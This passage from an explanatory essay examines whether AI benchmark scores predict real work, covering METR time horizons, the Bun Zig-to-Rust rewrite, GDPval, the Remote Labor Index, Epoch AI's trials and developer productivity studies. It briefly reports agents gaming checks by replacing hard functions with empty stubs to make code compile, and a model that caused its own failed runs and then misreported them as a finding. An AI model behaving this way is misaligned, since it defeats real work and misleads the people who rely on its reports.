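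The 80 per cent horizon is only twelve minutes, yet the success rate on tasks of several hours is 46 per cent. If both figures describe similar work, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and agents must fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. One possible reason, which Naam lists among the objections to the argument, is that some real tasks are impossible. For example, an experiment may rest on a mistaken idea, or a request may contradict itself. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect worker would never reach 80 per cent and so would have no 80 per cent horizon. Part of the factor of 33 therefore probably comes from the high success threshold, and the gap at 50 per cent success looks much smaller.

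METR concedes most of the criticism about realism. It calls the tasks "much 'cleaner'" than paid work and reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It also compares the human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who knows the code would finish sooner. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's work for a day.

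For forecasts, the important disagreement is over whether the trend carries over to real work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. If horizons on real work were always a thirty-third of benchmark horizons, they would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If they grow more slowly, the gap will keep widening. Naam argues that it is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the benchmark trend. One reason to take this seriously is that Epoch AI found the recent speed-up in AI progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

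Naam makes a strong case that agents are less capable at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Two companies have reported that real work is far harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, and METR agrees. Naam's case that agents are also improving more slowly at real work is weaker, because it rests on a few months of data from one company. That is too little to establish a trend, especially if the company's staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

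### The rewrite of Bun

One result from 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The aim was a mechanical translation that kept the old code's structure and changed the program's behaviour as little as possible.

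Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The new code initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies worked through these before moving on to Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run.

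The agents also failed in ways that a benchmark score wouldn't have predicted. They undid one another's work, and when Sumner told them to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when problems like these appeared.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so has an interest in the story. But the Rust version is in use. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. In support of this, Willison (2026) found a then-unreleased version of Bun in an installed copy of Claude Code.

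The Bun rewrite is strong evidence that coding agents are useful for more than toy problems. It was a far larger task than any in SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes take less than an hour. But it resembled a benchmark more than ordinary programming does, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and the test suite could check most of it automatically. The critics are right that models do best on checkable tasks, but some of those tasks are very valuable.

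The rewrite also doesn't show that Claude has a time horizon of a year. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and agents could translate many of Bun's 1,448 files in parallel. Other parts of the work, such as untangling the dependencies between modules, were harder to divide. The agents working on Bun also had constant review and an expert, Sumner, who corrected the process, whereas those in the maintainer study had one attempt and no feedback. Trials with developers are better suited to measuring how much a model helps a person who works with it this way.

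Stories like this one can't supply a validity coefficient, because calculating a correlation requires models with different scores and projects with different outcomes, and people mostly publish the projects that worked. Suppose the public knows of ten successful rewrites with a high-scoring model and two with a low-scoring one. The same twelve successes could occur with very different correlations between using the better-scoring model and succeeding. If 20 firms had tried each model, the success rates would be 50 and 10 per cent, and the correlation would be 0.44. If 50 firms had tried the high-scoring model and only 10 the other, both success rates would be 20 per cent and the correlation would be zero.

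To tell these cases apart, someone would have to register rewrites when they begin, record which model each firm uses, and count the rewrites that firms abandon.

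## Do scores predict success in other professional work?

Benchmark scores depend more on human judgement outside software, because a test suite can check most of a bug fix, but someone has to read a legal brief to tell whether it is good. Employers also seldom publish results to compare the scores with. Several benchmark makers have tried to get closer to real work by giving models tasks taken from actual jobs, an approach personnel psychologists proposed for testing job applicants decades ago.

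### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two kinds of predictor. A *sign* is a test of a general trait that should matter for the job, such as a reasoning test for trainee accountants. A *sample* is a piece of the job itself, such as finding the errors in a set of accounts. GPQA is a sign, because professionals aren't hired to answer multiple-choice science questions, while a benchmark in which the system writes a complete legal brief is a sample.

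Samples should predict better than signs because they draw on whatever mix of knowledge, skill and care the job needs, even if nobody can list everything in that mix. A sign works only if the tester has picked the right trait and that trait matters as much as the tester assumes.

Work samples seem to predict job performance only slightly better than cognitive tests. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gave work samples a validity (correlation with job performance) of 0.54, the highest of its 19 methods. But when Philip Roth and colleagues pooled the studies again in 2005, they found an average of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for rating error. Sackett and colleagues used the 0.33 in their 2022 revision, which put cognitive tests at 0.31. By Dunlap's rule, if two applicants are chosen at random, the one with the higher score will be the better performer 61 per cent of the time for a work sample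 and 60 per cent for a cognitive test.

This may be partly because people try harder during a short work sample than in everyday work. But supervisors' ratings agree poorly with work simulations, so 0.33 may underestimate how well work samples predict the work itself.

A good work sample could also predict how well applicants will perform, not just how they will rank, an advantage that a correlation can't show. An applicant who misses seven out of ten errors in a sample set of accounts will probably miss many on the job, whereas a reasoning score of 80 doesn't directly show how many they would miss. The sample has to resemble the rest of the job, though, and benchmark makers have chosen their samples in very different ways.

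### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

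For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compare a model's output with a professional's, without labels, and say which is better. A single comparison takes more than an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6 per cent. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

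That score counts ties as well as wins, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons and tied 14 per cent. With that many ties, a model equal to the professionals would win 43 per cent and score 57. Ties also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71 per cent, three points less than the Pro version, with 50 per cent wins and 21 per cent ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the gap is 6.5 points.

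The graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, so personal taste may have affected many of their judgments. They liked Claude Opus 4.1 especially for its formatting and slide layouts, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant might accept a somewhat worse layout in return for fewer errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, including how they looked on the page, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The win rate also counts every loss equally, whether a memo is slightly worse than the professional's or contains a ruinous mistake.

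GDPval leaves out most of what surrounds a task in an office. The model gets one precise request with all the files it needs, and it can't ask questions or see a colleague's comments. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also found that models did worse when requests gave less context, so scores would probably be lower if models had to work out what the client wanted.

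### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers on the platform Upwork to do, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project, and the clients paid an average of $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

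When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or 6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 per cent. The margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 points either way, so its lead is real, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects.

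Part of the rise comes from changes in the agents' setup rather than better models. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The agents of July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. The newer setup makes the scores a better measure of what agents can do, but the rise in scores exaggerates how fast the models themselves improved.

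Failed attempts also cost money, so a pass rate of 15.8 per cent doesn't mean that a client can save 15.8 per cent of the cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, more than the $600 the average client paid. Most attempts cost less than the limit, and a client could send the agent only the kinds of project it does well, but someone would still have to check which results were good.

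That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that opened the files as a client would, and adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems. On the new models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
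| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, so it was useful for comparing models, even though the level of its scores was badly wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge that can't operate 3D software will miss the flaws in the model, and the agents that do the work struggle with the same software.

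The projects are a skewed sample of remote work. The judges view the results in a web browser, so the benchmark's makers mostly chose projects that produce something to look at or listen to, such as product animations and floor plans. A firm that wants an agent to handle contracts or payroll can learn little from the benchmark.

### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting but 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks sample paid work and have people compare the model's output with a professional's. A score on one such benchmark evidently doesn't measure general professional ability.

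The difference between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results probably has more to do with the kind of output than with the length of the work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the freelance projects require visual judgement and unfamiliar design software. The freelance projects also took people about four times as long, but within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons for it. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so a moderate effect of length could have gone undetected.

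### All or nothing

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of work and has stricter scoring. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries supplied 1,490 assignments that would take a person hours to weeks, such as a legal filing or the design of a manufactured part. An agent passes only if the finished product is complete and correct. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the best system in July 2026 was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, with a pass rate of 26.2 per cent. On the hardest assignments, the average pass rate was 2.6 per cent, with Codex passing 8.6 per cent and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passing none.

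Strict scoring makes sense where one wrong figure can spoil a tax return. But it also turns small differences in quality into large differences in score. If an assignment has $k$ requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability $q$, its chance of passing is

$$P = q^k$$

If an assignment passes only when all ten of its requirements are met, and failures are independent, a model that meets each requirement 90 per cent of the time would pass about 35 per cent of assignments, and one that meets each 98 per cent of the time would pass about 82 per cent.

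*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, contains 70 requests from professionals, with 791 criteria in total, about 11 per request. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3 per cent of its attempts, and the median configuration did so in 19.3 per cent. Under the formula, those figures correspond to meeting about 92 and 86 per cent of the criteria. Failures tend to cluster in the same attempts, so the true shares may be lower, but the gap in quality could well be much smaller than the gap in pass rates.

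The measure a buyer needs depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work before it reaches the client. If nobody does, the strict pass rate is close to the right measure. If an employee will correct each draft, the number and severity of the errors matter more. The strict pass rate shows neither, because an agent that gets one cell wrong scores zero, the same as an agent that delivers nothing.

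### An employer's own standard

None of these benchmarks tests whether scores predict success for a particular employer. Epoch AI has come closest to testing this, because it publishes a benchmark index and has tried models on its own staff's work.

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the work by hand, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

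Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failing grade, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a human had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

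Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines these results with index scores from Mantell and Stewart and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

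| Model | Benchmark index | Score on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October, GPT-6 Astra had a slight lead on the index, but the work scores were level. The two November models were level on the index even though their work scores were far apart. An employer choosing between those two by index alone would have had no basis for the choice and could have ended up with noticeably worse work.

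This is still thin evidence against the index. Six models are too few to estimate a validity coefficient, since even an observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.98. The 17-point gap is uncertain too. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, its average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. Range restriction also applies, since the models are all near the top of the index.

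No model fully met the standard for employees on any task in November, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The choice of tasks partly explains this result. Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If an employer removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make models look incapable.

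The failures help show what the index misses. Models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, the kinds of task most benchmarks test. In research they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

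Another employer could easily get a different ranking. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, law and biology, put GPT-6.2 Astra first in the same month. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, nonetheless call the model bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be accurate for the tasks they cover. A work sample is most convincing for the job it comes from, so a firm with enough work to delegate would do better to run a small trial like Epoch AI's than to look for the leaderboard that best matches its work.

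### How much of the economy do benchmarks cover?

Most firms can't find a benchmark built from their kind of work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which mathematics and coding account for 39.7 per cent of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5 per cent of US jobs. GDPval covers 44 of the 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification. Even a benchmark that matches an occupation's title can be a poor guide to how well a model would do the job.

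Kan and colleagues think benchmarks should test the fields where leading models will matter most, rather than aim for broad coverage. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from the government's list, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of a leading model. Their approach is sensible for tracking the best models, but a government that wants to know how AI will affect office workers also needs tests of ordinary tasks.

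Wan and colleagues tried to cover all 2,087 work activities in the government's classification cheaply. They matched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to the activities and found enough material for only 143. For the rest, they had a model play a worker and write the requests. They put the cost of producing the requests at under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better because they require finished products, while the cheaper ones often require only an intermediate step.

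They also estimated where AI could save time, by having a model play a worker who does a task step by step with a chatbot. Of the 7,159 tasks on which the simulated worker saved at least a quarter of the time, 79 per cent were ones for which people used Claude little or not at all. Physical work was the most common obstacle to saving time, and private data and proprietary software were also important obstacles. Nobody measured the savings on real workers, so the estimate could be far off. But GDPval excludes tasks with private data and proprietary software by design, so you can't tell from a model's score how often they would stop a firm from using the model at all.

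### One benchmark predicting another

Wan and colleagues then tested whether their cheap benchmarks predict GDPval scores. They wrote 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations and used a model as a judge to compare ten models' answers with those of a reference model. The correlation between the resulting scores and GDPval scores for the same occupation averaged 0.67. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though two of the nine results were not statistically significant.

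The correlation of 0.67 is imprecise. For a single occupation with ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the uncertainty only somewhat, because the same models appear in each. The ten were also older models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranged from small to large, so they were easier to rank than today's leading models.

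The result also doesn't show that a benchmark for lawyers measures anything specific to legal work. Models ranked similarly across most of the work activities, and Zhu found that GDPval scores correlate closely with scores on other benchmarks. A stronger test would check whether the lawyers' benchmark predicts GDPval's legal scores better than the accountants' benchmark does. If it doesn't, the advantage over general benchmarks may come from the format, since both the cheap benchmarks and GDPval compare whole answers to work requests, while many general benchmarks check short answers. The judge's preferences may also contribute. Of the benchmarks made from real conversations, 37 had a clear winner, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, won 35 of those.

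More fundamentally, GDPval is the criterion here, and GDPval is itself a benchmark. The 0.67 is useful to someone who wants a rough GDPval ranking without paying experts. To get from there to real work, one also needs the correlation between GDPval and the work. Suppose that it is 0.50. By the same bounds that applied to the general factor, the correlation between the cheap benchmark and the work could then be anywhere from

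$$0.67 \times 0.50 - \sqrt{(1-0.67^2)(1-0.50^2)} \approx -0.31$$

to 0.98. If the two benchmarks have nothing in common with the work except what GDPval measures, it would be about 0.34. Checking that would take records of how clients or employers received the same models' work, occupation by occupation.

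## Do better models make the people who use them more effective?

Benchmarks of coding and professional work mostly score what a model produces by itself. But many people use a model as an assistant and decide for themselves what to do with its answers. They care about uplift, which is how much better they do with the model than without it.

Uplift can be small even when the model is very good. Let $m$ be the chance that the model gives a correct answer at some point in the conversation, $a$ the chance that the person then adopts it, and $b$ the chance that the person otherwise finds the answer without the model's help. The chance of success with the model is

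$$P = ma + (1 - ma)\,b$$

and uplift is $P$ minus the person's chance of success with no model at all.

A benchmark gives the model a complete question, so its score is closer to the highest value $m$ could reach than to the value of $m$ in use. Real users leave out important details, which lowers $m$, and they misread or ignore good answers, which lowers $a$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3, a model that raises $m$ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the person's success rate only from 45 to 49 per cent. Uplift can be negative, because someone who relies on a chatbot may search and think less for themselves, which lowers $b$.

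### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the model's answers, the conversation and the person's final answer separately. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used what they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

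Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios written for the trial. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from a list drawn up by doctors.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
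| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of success in naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the model users, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group did. People with and without a model did not clearly differ on the level of care. The models' own advice on care was right only a little more than half the time, so people had less to gain from following it.

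Some of the loss happened because users left out information the models needed. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but in conversations with people they did so in only 66 to 73 per cent. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

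An even larger loss, at least 34 points on average, came between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This suggests that users had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, rather than simply ignoring good advice.

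The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The trial is strong evidence that medical knowledge in a model doesn't automatically reach the user. It's weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. A newer model that asks better follow-up questions could avoid much of the first loss. The participants also acted out a scenario for £2.25, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or read the answers more carefully.

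### Exam scores and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. For the first, they picked 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score on a topic with its users' success on the matching scenario and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

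The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a moderate relationship between exam scores and users' success, because some topics had very few questions, with only 6 on tinnitus and 10 on brain haemorrhage. On 6 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will get scores with a standard deviation of about 16 points, enough noise to hide such a relationship. The comparison was also mostly between topics, and a trial with three models can't show whether models with higher exam scores generally help their users more. It does show that a model's exam score can't be used as an estimate of its users' success rate.

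The second test replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted the same three models. The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

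If simulations worked perfectly, people would do ten points better on a scenario where simulated patients did ten points better, which is a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. The margins of error are 0.25 or more, so the results are consistent with a weak relationship but not with a slope near 1. Developers who test a medical chatbot on simulated patients are therefore likely to miss many of the ways real conversations fail.

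### A system that beats doctors in simulation

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much more recent medical system, MAI-DxO, in October, along with a paper in *Science*. The system has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, gives the main results. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general doctors with textbooks and web searches and 22 per cent without them. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

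These scores are impressive, and the test was harder than an exam because the system had to decide what to ask. Choosing the questions addresses one of the failures in the Oxford trial, where users often didn't know which symptoms mattered. But the study compared the system with doctors, so it doesn't show whether doctors do better when they use it. The comparison was also a little unfair to the doctors, since specialists or teams normally handle such cases.

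The scores don't show how much the system would help a doctor. If a doctor who is right 36 per cent of the time follows the system in a quarter of cases, with no sense of when it is right, the doctor's accuracy rises to only 48 per cent. A doctor who always followed it would reach 83 per cent, and one who could also spot its mistakes would do better still. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies that give some reason for caution. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model only marginally outperformed those without. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

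According to Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, so its score will probably keep rising as models improve. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation didn't establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has begun studying this with real patients at a Boston hospital.

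### METR's developer trial of early 2025

Programmers are better placed to benefit from AI, because they can test a model's answer before relying on it. But METR found that AI slowed down the experienced open-source developers it studied (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The trial had 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Listing the tasks in advance was important because developers using AI might otherwise split their work into more pieces and look more productive.

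The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. They were fairly good at estimating work in general, since their predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual ones.

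Developers were slower with AI partly because they spent time checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line of AI code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing prompts.

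A simple rule shows when this is worth it. Suppose that prompting the AI and checking its work takes time $c$, that it succeeds with probability $p$, and that the developer otherwise does the task by hand in time $T$. The expected time with AI is $c + (1-p)T$, which is less than $T$ only if

$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

The same model can speed up one person and slow down another. If prompting and checking take 15 minutes, a newcomer who needs two hours for the task saves time on average as long as the AI succeeds more than one time in eight. An expert who could do it in 20 minutes needs it to succeed more than three times in four. This fits the trial's moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best.

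Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most developers. Their participants were experts working on large, old projects with high standards, where the AI lacked a lot of unwritten knowledge. The tools they used are also long out of date, so the 19 per cent slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between how fast developers thought they worked with AI and how fast they actually worked is more likely to have lasted.

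### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February:

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
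| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

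This bias makes the measured saving too small. Suppose that AI cuts the time by 40 per cent on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the other half, and that all tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 20 per cent. The measured saving would be 13 per cent if the developer withheld from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, and zero if the developer withheld all of them.

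Randomisation can't fix this, because it makes the tasks with and without AI comparable only among those that developers submit. Some developers in the second trial also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem, because it can make even the submitted tasks no longer comparable. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

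The choice of tasks can also make AI look more useful than it is. Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of task that suit AI. A large time saving on a task that a developer would never have done by hand is worth less than it seems. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers, so better tools don't fully explain the change since the first trial.

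TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20 per cent. TFD chose values that lean towards a large effect, but 20 per cent isn't an upper limit. Developers held back tasks because they expected AI to help with them more than usual, so the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the sample.

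METR considered several new designs. Assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from choosing which tasks are studied, but the task may not resemble their normal work.

### Does upgrading to a better model help?

All these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Someone choosing between two models needs to know how much more the better one would help, and few studies have tested this directly.

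METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can make people more effective, but it comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of task models do best on.

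Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers had to go back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, for two and a half weeks. Yining Hua of Harvard studied this as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, the downgrade barely changed developers' merge rates. Five model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably increase the amount of merged work either. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference.

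The two results don't necessarily conflict. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the difference METR measured. Merging code also depends on reviewers, meetings and decisions about what to build. If a better model speeds up a share $w$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1 - w + w/s}$$

With $w$ = 0.3 and $s$ = 1.8, the overall speedup is only 1.15, which would be easy to miss in two and a half weeks of data. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar bottleneck in a study where developers with AI tools wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software.

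The amount of code is easy to count but is a poor measure of uplift. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies an uplift of more than two times for Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The argument depends on the new code being as good as the old and no more verbose, which is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more code for the same expected amount of work, even though they were slower. The difference in the amount of code could be due to chance.

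Asking people how much AI helps them isn't much more reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. The developers in the first trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overrated its help by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents did the same, AI would have raised the value of their work by only about a third. This is a rough guide, because time saved and value aren't the same. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

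## Do dangerous-capability scores predict real misuse?

A model that helps programmers work faster could also help criminals do more harm. AI companies therefore run *dangerous-capability tests*, which measure what a model knows or can do in fields such as virology and hacking, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 models, treats all three as having "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Finding out whether models with higher scores on these tests lead to more harm is much harder than finding out whether models with higher coding scores write better code.

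### From a score to harm

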